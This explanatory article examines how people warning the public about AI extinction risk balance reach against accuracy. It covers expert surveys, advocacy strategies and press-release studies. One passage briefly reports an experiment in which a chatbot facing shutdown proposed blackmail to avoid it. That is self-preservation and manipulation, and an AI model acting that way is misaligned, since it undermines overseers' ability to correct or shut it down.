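# How public communicators on AI risk balance audience reach against accuracy and credibility

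## Who tells the public about AI risk, and what reach, accuracy and credibility mean

Public communication about AI risk includes the books, articles, videos, posts and campaigns people use to warn a general audience that artificial intelligence could do serious harm. Some of the harms are familiar, such as lost jobs and fraud. Others are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. All these communicators have to decide how much to simplify and dramatise. A shorter, more alarming message may reach more people, but it may also misstate the evidence or make listeners who know the subject trust the speaker less.

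### The communicators

Researchers can speak from experience inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The copy of his post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views, more than most campaigns will ever get.

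Campaign groups such as ControlAI, a British nonprofit, exist to change policy. The best-known authors are probably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he considers extinction the most likely outcome. Journalists mostly relay and test what others claim. For example, days after Coxon resigned, Tom Chivers of the news site Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that the researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

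The last group is people who make videos. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers, and chooses his own subjects. Hank Green is a science educator with a large following, and ControlAI paid for an episode of his show SciShow. Who pays for a video affects how much viewers trust it, so independent and sponsored creators should be considered separately. Many people fit more than one description, though. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, left Anthropic, founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, and now appears in viral videos.

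### From elite institutions to the general public

Most of this outreach is new. In April 2026 the Washington Post reported, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that rich donors from the technology industry had spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars, through grants and nonprofits, persuading elite institutions that existential risk deserved their attention. The money produced a supply of trained people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but not much for the general public to watch.

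According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field deliberately neglected the public because it believed that a small group of clever people with access to executives and officials could do the job, and that publicity might set off the race they feared. The fear of publicity had some basis. Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a mass readership, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

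The Post reports several reasons for the change of course. Ladish thinks research on how AI might evade control is now plentiful, but people who can explain it are scarce. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, points to a "massive awareness gap" and says people now get their information from creators. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, a poor result for a decade of spending if that spending was aimed at the public. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, sees an opportunity in the anger at AI companies on both the left and the right. For these reasons, programmes now train and pay creators.

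According to ControlAI's own figures, all the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. This is good evidence that a group can pay to reach an audience it could not build itself. View counts don't measure whether viewers understood the message, believed it or acted on it.

### Reach, accuracy, fidelity and credibility

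Reach is how many people see or hear a message, counted in views, readers or minutes watched. These counts can't be converted into one another. Many of Coxon's 24.1 million views were presumably people glancing for a second as they scrolled, whereas a view of a SciShow episode may be several minutes of attention. Some evaluators therefore count viewer-minutes (one person watching a video for one minute) or quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs), which weight each minute by who is watching, what the message is and how well it gets across.

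Accuracy is how well a message matches the evidence, including how much certainty the evidence supports. Evidence that AI could cause human extinction, for example, may fall far short of showing that it will. A hedge is a word, range or caveat used to show the audience that a claim is uncertain.

Fidelity is how much of the intended message the audience takes away undistorted. Ladish told a room of creators that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to people outside the field: "No one will understand you." A talk full of such terms could be accurate and have almost no fidelity. Fidelity can also be low when the words are plain. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and also wrote that "the risk from present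 models is low". A reader who comes away afraid of current chatbots has missed the second point.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker, and it depends on how competent, honest and independent the speaker seems. These qualities can conflict. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind knows the systems from the inside, but in a filmed interview she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A movement can also lose credibility. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, counts expert credibility among the AI safety community's strongest assets, and told Transformer that he fears a badly run popular campaign would ruin it.

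### Three ways to be inaccurate

A message can contain a false statement, as the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) did. It said Anthropic researchers put the chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade" at more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, as the article made clear further down, so the summary shortened the period by about six years. Most likely, somebody combined his number with Coxon's date.

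A message can also state something true with false confidence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, agreed on BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Hinton as saying that there *is* a 10% chance. It also quotes him calling the figure not unreasonable, which keeps some of the hedge that the number alone would lose.

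The hardest case is a true detail chosen so that it misleads. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot, faced with a shutdown, raised blackmail as a way to avoid it. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his account the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who takes the title for the main finding is wrong about the experiment.

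Statistics can also mislead when quoted accurately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. NDTV cited the study in a story about the end of humanity, but it printed the threshold and introduced the figure as one of the less alarming ones, so an attentive reader would not be misled. If a short clip left out the threshold, as it easily might, a "10% chance of catastrophe" would still be accurate, but most listeners would take it to mean extinction.

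An ordinary fact-checker would catch the wrong decade but let the "murder" title through. They would catch false confidence only if they knew how much confidence the evidence allows.

### Why accuracy is hard to judge

Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 round gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The latest round dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Its median was 10% and its mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article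 on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A communicator who said that the median had doubled in a year would be telling the truth but probably overstating the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the mean moved by only two points.

The spread of answers matters more than either average. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Anyone who checks a script by asking chatbots will therefore see much closer agreement than there is among people.

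There are good reasons to treat the survey figures with caution. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied in the latest round, and AI Impacts thinks the sample under-represents staff at the leading companies. The question covers disempowerment as well as death, and has no deadline. Answers also depend heavily on wording, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the known limits of expert surveys. In the latest round, researchers expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

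Newer panels have answered different questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the first days of October 2026, the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported from Romania that about 30% found this very plausible and 8% not at all plausible. The Cybernews survey is the most recent, but its sample is small.

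Some individual estimates are more extreme. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% in a series of interviews that Palisade filmed with current and former lab staff. Palisade warns that its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a higher figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development.

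People with similar training disagree widely about AI risk. To find out why, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. This doesn't show that learning the arguments produces concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read them, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

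Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and on that view a percentage for extinction is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Her objection carries weight against the numbers, but anybody can still check whether a communicator describes expert opinion correctly. "Many AI researchers think there is a real chance of this, and they disagree enormously about how big" is accurate, while "Scientists agree that AI will probably kill us" and "no serious scientist believes this" are not. The Post's statement that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species is consistent with the surveys, since AI Impacts did not specify a date in its question.

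### What the outreach is for

Communicators also want different things, and a message that serves one aim can be useless for another.

Awareness means that people know of the risk, and its intended audience is the general public. Polls measure awareness, and they indicate that many people already have it. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts that result with how little anyone had done about the risk. Salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, is harder to achieve. Seismic found that existential risk ranked last, which suggests that people can believe in the risk without giving it much thought.

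Pollsters measure support for AI policy by asking voters about rules, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) collected five differently worded national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Campaigners learn more from polls on a specific proposal. In a Data for Progress poll that described a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, 68% of likely voters backed the bill.

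Political action needs far fewer people, but they have to call a legislator, turn up or change their vote. Reach is measured here by how many people take part, and the numbers have been low. The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to ordinary audiences, told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", which is quite a different message from giving them a probability of extinction.

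Recruits to the field are an even smaller group. They come from informed niche audiences, which are small groups with prior knowledge or unusual influence, such as technical students, researchers and officials. Applications and career changes are the relevant measures of success, and a long, precise essay read by 5,000 of the right people might recruit more of them than a video with five million viewers.

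### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of media coverage can show which wording is associated with more attention, but they rarely show what readers believed afterwards. Randomised experiments can show how messages affect beliefs, because they assign messages by chance, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the messages. But the setting is artificial, because participants read what a researcher gives them and usually answer minutes later. Surveys record which messages people say they find convincing, but people sometimes misjudge what would change their minds.

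Before-and-after studies measure how a real audience's views change at an event, but they have no comparison group and the attendees chose to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at around 50% before anyone had spoken, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Changes in that audience's views are weak evidence of how people who didn't attend would respond. Cost-effectiveness estimates put different projects on one scale, but the ranking depends on the weights the evaluator picks. Case histories give the most detail but the weakest evidence about causes. For example, Spartz's video became popular after he changed the title, but nobody tested the two titles against each other.

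Much of the best experimental work concerns vaccines, disease or the climate, where communicators can usually start from agreed findings and ask how best to convey them. Communicators on extinction risk have to convey expert estimates that range from 0% to 70%.

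## Arguments for reaching many people and for keeping the message exact

People who agree that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to tell the public. Some want to shock people first and explain the uncertainty later. Others would rather explain the subject properly to a few people, say exactly what they believe, or begin with harms that voters already worry about, such as job losses. Most of the arguments rest on experience and anecdote, and the people making them often run the kind of campaign they recommend.

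### Shock first, qualify later

In 2026 one supporter of AI safety counted nine emails on the subject in one week. They averaged 2,699 words, most were full of links to longer articles, and one strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The supporter admired the emails and wouldn't have changed a word, but thought nearly everyone else needs a single line or data point, without caveats or even a justification.

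Under this proposal, communicators first make people feel that AI is frightening and that they must do something. They can leave the caveats until pausing AI is inside the Overton window, the range of policies people treat as respectable enough to discuss. Supporters think the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have put AI risk on the front pages, but that the AI safety community stopped its momentum by repeatedly saying that the matter was more complicated and that many scenarios end well. In their account, the public concluded that the subject was difficult and probably less worrying than it had sounded.

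Some of this is surely right. Someone with two minutes can't absorb ten pages, and a short message may give them a truer picture than a long one they abandon. But it is only a guess that caveats stopped the slogan from spreading. The slogan is also an odd example of useful exaggeration, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe it. People who think extinction is possible but unlikely couldn't repeat it without saying something they think is false.

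The second stage is hard to deliver, too. Many people who see a viral line will never see the follow-up, and some who do will feel the speaker tricked them the first time. Old statements also resurface. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

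A message can be short without being exaggerated. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) points out that everybody in science knows the phrase "correlation is not causation", and he suggests his title as an equally handy phrase for risk. His phrase means that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a rough standard. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, is about half a million times higher. The comparison is crude, but a speaker who accepts anything like that standard does not need to claim that extinction is likely.

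Critics call one version of this reasoning "Pascal's mugging". They object that if tiny probabilities count, an imaginary disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle lowers the bar for investigating a danger, but not for announcing that the danger is certain. "Big bang, low bar" is a weak slogan because it doesn't mention AI or death.

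### Speak to fewer people in more depth

The case for small audiences comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible, and that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), ranks ways of spreading ideas by how likely they are to keep the nuance. It starts from the children's game of telephone, in which a message usually gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. If the players forwarded an email instead, the last one would get the original text.

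Vaughan judges a medium by how many ideas it has room for, how deeply it can treat them, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long private conversation does well on all of them but reaches only one person.

A cautionary example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Its supporters had set out the case in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, which covered questions such as who would otherwise take the job. The press turned it into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The headlines probably reached many thousands of times more readers than the paper did, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided that the extra reach didn't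 justify the distortion. It moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and conferences.

A distorted message could be worse than none, though this isn't obvious. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* includes a model that separates awareness (how much people know about a set of ideas) from inclination (how favourably they view them). A crude message may raise awareness and win some early supporters while putting off people who would have liked a careful version. The movement then grows faster at first but has fewer potential members. If this applies to AI, a viewer who first hears about extinction risk through clickbait may ignore a sober explanation years later. The model includes no estimate of how often that happens.

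The harm also depends on what people misunderstand. Someone who thinks extinction is certain, when the speaker said it was possible, may still support sensible safety rules, while someone who thinks today's chatbots are about to kill everyone may lose interest when nothing happens.

Explaining an idea in depth doesn't guarantee the response the author wants, either. CEA favours books because they convey ideas faithfully, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Some readers presumably understood its warning well and drew a different conclusion about what to do.

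The best reply to the fidelity model is that other people will describe the ideas on social media even if careful communicators stay off it. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media, agrees that conversations, books and podcasts should be the backbone of the effort. It objects only to staying off social media, because the audience there will then meet an "almost you", a slightly wrong version of the ideas, with no accurate version to compare it with.

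This reply is stronger for AI than for most of effective altruism, because AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on persuasion. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Anton Leicht, who worries about explaining existential risk to the "lowest common denominator", accepts that insiders now understand AI very differently from the rest of the world, and told Transformer that he doesn't "have a solution to it".

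### Say what you believe, including extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, studied for years how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI (2024) announced that it had put policy, communications and governance research ahead of that technical work. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

People advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility for when it mattered. MIRI refused, partly because many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, including some whose staff agree with MIRI in private. It also believes audiences can tell when somebody is manipulating them. Its most important reason is that a watered-down case can't motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI expects some people to take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, but thinks its reputation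 for straight talk will survive.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares applies the last reason to SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares concluded the opposite. He suspects that politicians found it fishy for people who really thought everyone was going to die to ask for annual reports, and so saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry.

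He admits that he and his friend each saw the same events as support for what they already thought, and a single veto can't settle the question.

*The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) recounts how experts warned ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding rules, and advised it to discuss "current issues" instead. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. A commenter objected that the post doesn't identify the experts or report exactly what they said. Still, the result is strong evidence that many politicians will listen. It doesn't show that blunt briefings work better than mild ones, because ControlAI had no comparison group and lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't.

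Reticence seems common. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports a word search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses other phrasings of the same worry, and a reader who looked more broadly found concerns about loss of control in about 7% of the submissions.

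The essay also describes how around ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk, though most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own. CeSIA had itself once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now thinks was a mistake.

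A sincere statement can still be inaccurate. MIRI writes that misaligned AI systems smarter than humans *will* kill everyone. MIRI believes this, but most surveyed researchers are far less certain. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* praised the candour but argued that Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting how AI will develop. Another answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months' time. The comparison is partly fair, but climate scientists can check their models against past temperatures, while there are no past superintelligences against which to check predictions about AI.

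A speaker can avoid much of this problem by saying "I believe" and adding that many experts disagree. Soares's idea of courage allows this, because it concerns the content of a message, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. MIRI also planned a short, powerful book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. The reference helps only the readers who look it up, and presumably most won't.

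Bluntness can also make an organisation lose access. CeSIA's head says that international institutions invite the group partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups hit a "glass ceiling" there. In mature policy fields, groups deal with this by splitting roles, with some working inside the institutions and others applying pressure from outside. This works only if the inside groups don't disown what the outside groups say whenever it becomes awkward.

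### Start with jobs, children and data centres

Sherman's main worry is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. Nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest child wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman says campaigners should seek out people with worries like these if they want a real movement.

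Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the familiar harms and the extreme ones are both caused by executives and investors who answer to nobody. He describes jobs, surveillance and children's safety as the "symptoms" that will bring people to a protest. The public does worry more about job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance than about existential risk from AI.

Leicht objects that a movement with many causes will drop existential risk when it comes to writing laws. Child safety bills and data-centre moratoriums can attract supporters without making superintelligence any safer. ControlAI similarly refuses to support policies that don't address extinction, and gives data-centre moratoriums as an example. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that have organised will decide what the laws contain. Both arguments could be right, since a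 coalition may be the only way to be heard, and its members may still give up existential risk first.

The more serious objection is about honesty. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who advocate stopping the race to build superhuman AI, argue that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions. They had in mind AI safety experts who publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, while privately thinking that development should stop. Leahy and Alfour write that, because of those endorsements, people have often told them they hold a minority view.

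A reader's reply to the essay is at least as good as the essay. The reader argued that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they misrepresent what they would prefer. The reader also objected to the word "lie", since most people would call this kind of concealment misleading rather than lying.

The same distinction applies to jobs and extinction. A campaigner who worries about both misleads nobody by talking about jobs first, and Sherman openly tells reporters his main concern. But a campaigner who doesn't believe the warnings about jobs, or who hides the larger aim from people whose support depends on not knowing it, is deceiving them. One practical test is whether supporters would feel tricked if they later learned the speaker's main worry. A parent who joined a campaign for safer chatbots might well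 feel tricked on finding that its leaders wanted to halt AI development altogether. A speaker could usually prevent this by saying near the start, "You'll notice the effect on jobs first, but I worry most about losing control."

Communicators who state their concerns indirectly can also underestimate their audience. Soares recalls a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied by describing much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. This is one anecdote from someone with a view to promote, but the other guests had clearly misjudged the official.

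Some critics instead want communicators to leave out the extreme risks altogether. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price questions the need to choose between present and future risks, since the same institutions will have to govern both.

### Messages pass through other people

The general public and informed niche audiences are connected. In the two-step flow of influence, mass media first reach opinion leaders, whom others trust on a subject, and these leaders then persuade their friends, colleagues and followers. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed the idea after studying how voters in an Ohio county chose a candidate in the 1940 presidential election.

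CeSIA's head describes something similar in government, where a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, and the advisers get theirs partly from the media. In this view, the people to convince are the 100 to 1,000 who set policy or surround those who do, and many of them also watch YouTube. They include staffers, think-tank researchers and prominent journalists.

A strict choice between broad and niche audiences makes little sense, because a message aimed at one also reaches the other. An exaggerated video with five million views will reach some researchers and officials' aides, who are the viewers most likely to spot the exaggeration. If they then tell others not to trust the speaker, the loss is much larger than their share of the views. Speaking only to experts just delays the distortion, because they will simplify the message when they repeat it. Giving them a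 short version that is already accurate helps.

Campaigners have started planning to reach people through several channels. MIRI expects a newcomer to hear about the risk on a talk show or social media, look up a book or website, and then follow MIRI online for regular reminders. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials, so a legislator may hear from both the campaign and the public.

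Exact content can sometimes reach many people too. The French YouTuber Mr Phi made a viral video checking claims by Luc Julia, a prominent sceptic about AI risk. According to the head of CeSIA, the video showed that several of the claims were wrong.

The two-step flow has probably weakened since the 1940s, because recommendation algorithms now show videos to people who haven't first heard about the subject from an opinion leader. Those viewers get their first impression from the video.

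### A toy model of when exaggeration pays

A small calculation shows how the arguments fit together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any study.

Suppose an exact message is worth 1. If an exaggerated version reaches three times as many people, but each takes away only 60% of what the speaker intended, it is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. On these numbers, someone who will speak only once should exaggerate.

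But most campaigners speak more than once. Suppose the exaggeration makes audiences trust them less, so that each later message is worth 0.7 instead of 1. After T later messages, the exact speaker has a total of 1 + T and the exaggerator has 1.8 + 0.7T. The exaggerator's initial lead of 0.8 shrinks by 0.3 with each later message, so it is gone by the third.

Now suppose the exaggerated message also attracts new followers, making the audience for every later message 50% larger. Each later message is then worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, which is more than the exact speaker gets, so the exaggerator stays ahead forever.

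| Later messages (T) | Exact: 1 + T | Exaggerated, same later audience: 1.8 + 0.7T | Exaggerated, later audience half as large again: 1.8 + 1.05T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 11 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

The long-run effect of exaggeration depends on the fraction of its value each later message keeps and the factor by which the exaggeration enlarges the later audience. If the product of the two is at least 1, exaggeration keeps its lead however often the speaker returns; otherwise it eventually loses. When later messages keep 0.7 of their value, the audience has to grow by about 43% to make up for it. If it grows by 20%, the exact speaker catches up at the fifth later message and leads from then on.

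The number of later messages matters only when the result is below 1, but then it matters a great deal. CeSIA's head argues that persuasion takes repetition, and cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If legislators change their minds as slowly, a serious campaign will need many more than three messages, and even a small lasting loss of trust could outweigh the gains from one viral success.

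The model understates the harm of exaggeration. It assumes that a garbled message is always worth something, but a viewer who comes away with the wrong idea may do harm. It also assumes that the exaggerator bears all the consequences. In practice, the public may decide that everyone who warns about AI exaggerates, and careful speakers then lose trust because of a video they had nothing to do with. Each individual therefore has more reason to exaggerate than the movement as a whole does.

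## Media studies: whether caveats and exact wording cost attention

In the toy model, an exaggerated message was assumed to reach three times as many people as an exact one. Researchers who measured how wording affects attention, mostly in health and general news, found far smaller effects for caveats and emotional words. The findings don't all agree, though. Caveats seem to have little effect on what journalists cover, but people share hedged posts slightly less, and false stories have spread much further than true ones on Twitter.

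### Press releases

Health journalists rely heavily on the press releases that universities use to announce new research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the journal articles they were based on and 668 news stories about them. They called a release exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by giving readers more direct advice, describing a correlation as a cause, or applying a result from animals to people. Each kind of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of releases.

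Journalists mostly kept the wording they received. When a press release contained exaggeration, 58% to 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% to 18% when it didn't. A group that warns about AI should therefore expect reporters to repeat exaggerations in its press releases.

The researchers also checked whether exaggerated releases were more likely to get at least one news story:

| Kind of exaggeration | Coverage without it | Coverage with it | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
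|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 52% | 59% | −6 to +21 points |
| Correlation described as cause | 50% | 57% | −9 to +22 points |
| Animal result applied to people | 43% | 50% | −13 to +27 points |

Sumner and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was little evidence of a benefit from exaggeration, but the table doesn't rule one out. Exaggerated releases did about seven points better in each comparison, and the confidence intervals (the ranges of differences that fit the data reasonably well) include gains of more than 20 points. The releases also described different studies. If press officers exaggerate mainly when a finding is dull, the exaggeration may have made up for a weak story, and the comparison would hide its effect.

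An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the wording at random. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) persuaded nine British press offices to send them drafts of 312 releases. They randomly chose which changes to suggest for each draft, and the press offices could refuse them. One suggestion was to match the causal claims to the evidence, so that "wine increases cancer risk" became "wine may increase cancer risk" if the study was only correlational. Another was to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some drafts got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant synonym change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

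Matching claims to evidence made no difference to coverage, which was 55% both with and without the suggestion. Coverage was 53% with the added sentence and 56% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The groups ended up with very similar releases because many press officers already wrote carefully and turned down a lot of the suggestions. Main claims matched the evidence in 91% of releases where the researchers had planned to align them, but also in 82% of the others. The added sentence appeared in 40% of the releases where it was planned and 17% of the others, a difference of 23 points. If the three-point drop in coverage was real and came entirely from those extra sentences, each one would have cut a release's chance of coverage by about 13 points (3 divided by 0.23). The trial is generally encouraging for careful writers, but it can't rule out an effect of that size.

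Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of their randomly assigned group. This comparison gave the opposite result, with releases that contained the added sentence getting more coverage (66% against 52%). The same was true among correlational studies alone, where the sentence was always a caveat. But press officers had chosen which sentences to keep, and they may have been more willing to keep caveats about studies that were newsworthy anyway.

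About 20% of news stories included the caveat when the press release contained it, and almost none did when the release left it out. Journalists will usually drop a communicator's caveat, but they will almost never add one that is missing.

Press offices have had a chance to see whether more cautious releases get less attention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of relevant releases overstating causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the widely publicised study by Sumner and colleagues. The samples were small enough that the fall could be due to chance, and other things may have changed too.

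### Readers' interest in stories with caveats

A published story can still bore its readers. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave 164 people nine short science stories online. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some with a specific caveat explaining a weakness of the study, and some with no caveat. After each story, half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed and the other half rated how interesting the story was, both from 0 to 100.

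The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Neither changed interest by as much as half a point. To check that the interest question could detect differences, the team ran another experiment with two stories they expected young adults to like and two they expected them to find boring. The choice of story changed interest by 10 points, while adding a caveat changed it by 0.2.

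One experiment added irrelevant caveats to stories about research. A story about testosterone and empathy, for example, included a caveat about activity in a brain region that had no bearing on the conclusion. Readers still rated the researchers as less confident, by about six points. So readers can learn from a hedge that a speaker is unsure without learning what the speaker is unsure about. This could be a serious problem for communicating AI risk, because readers might mistake doubt about when a danger could arrive for doubt about whether it exists.

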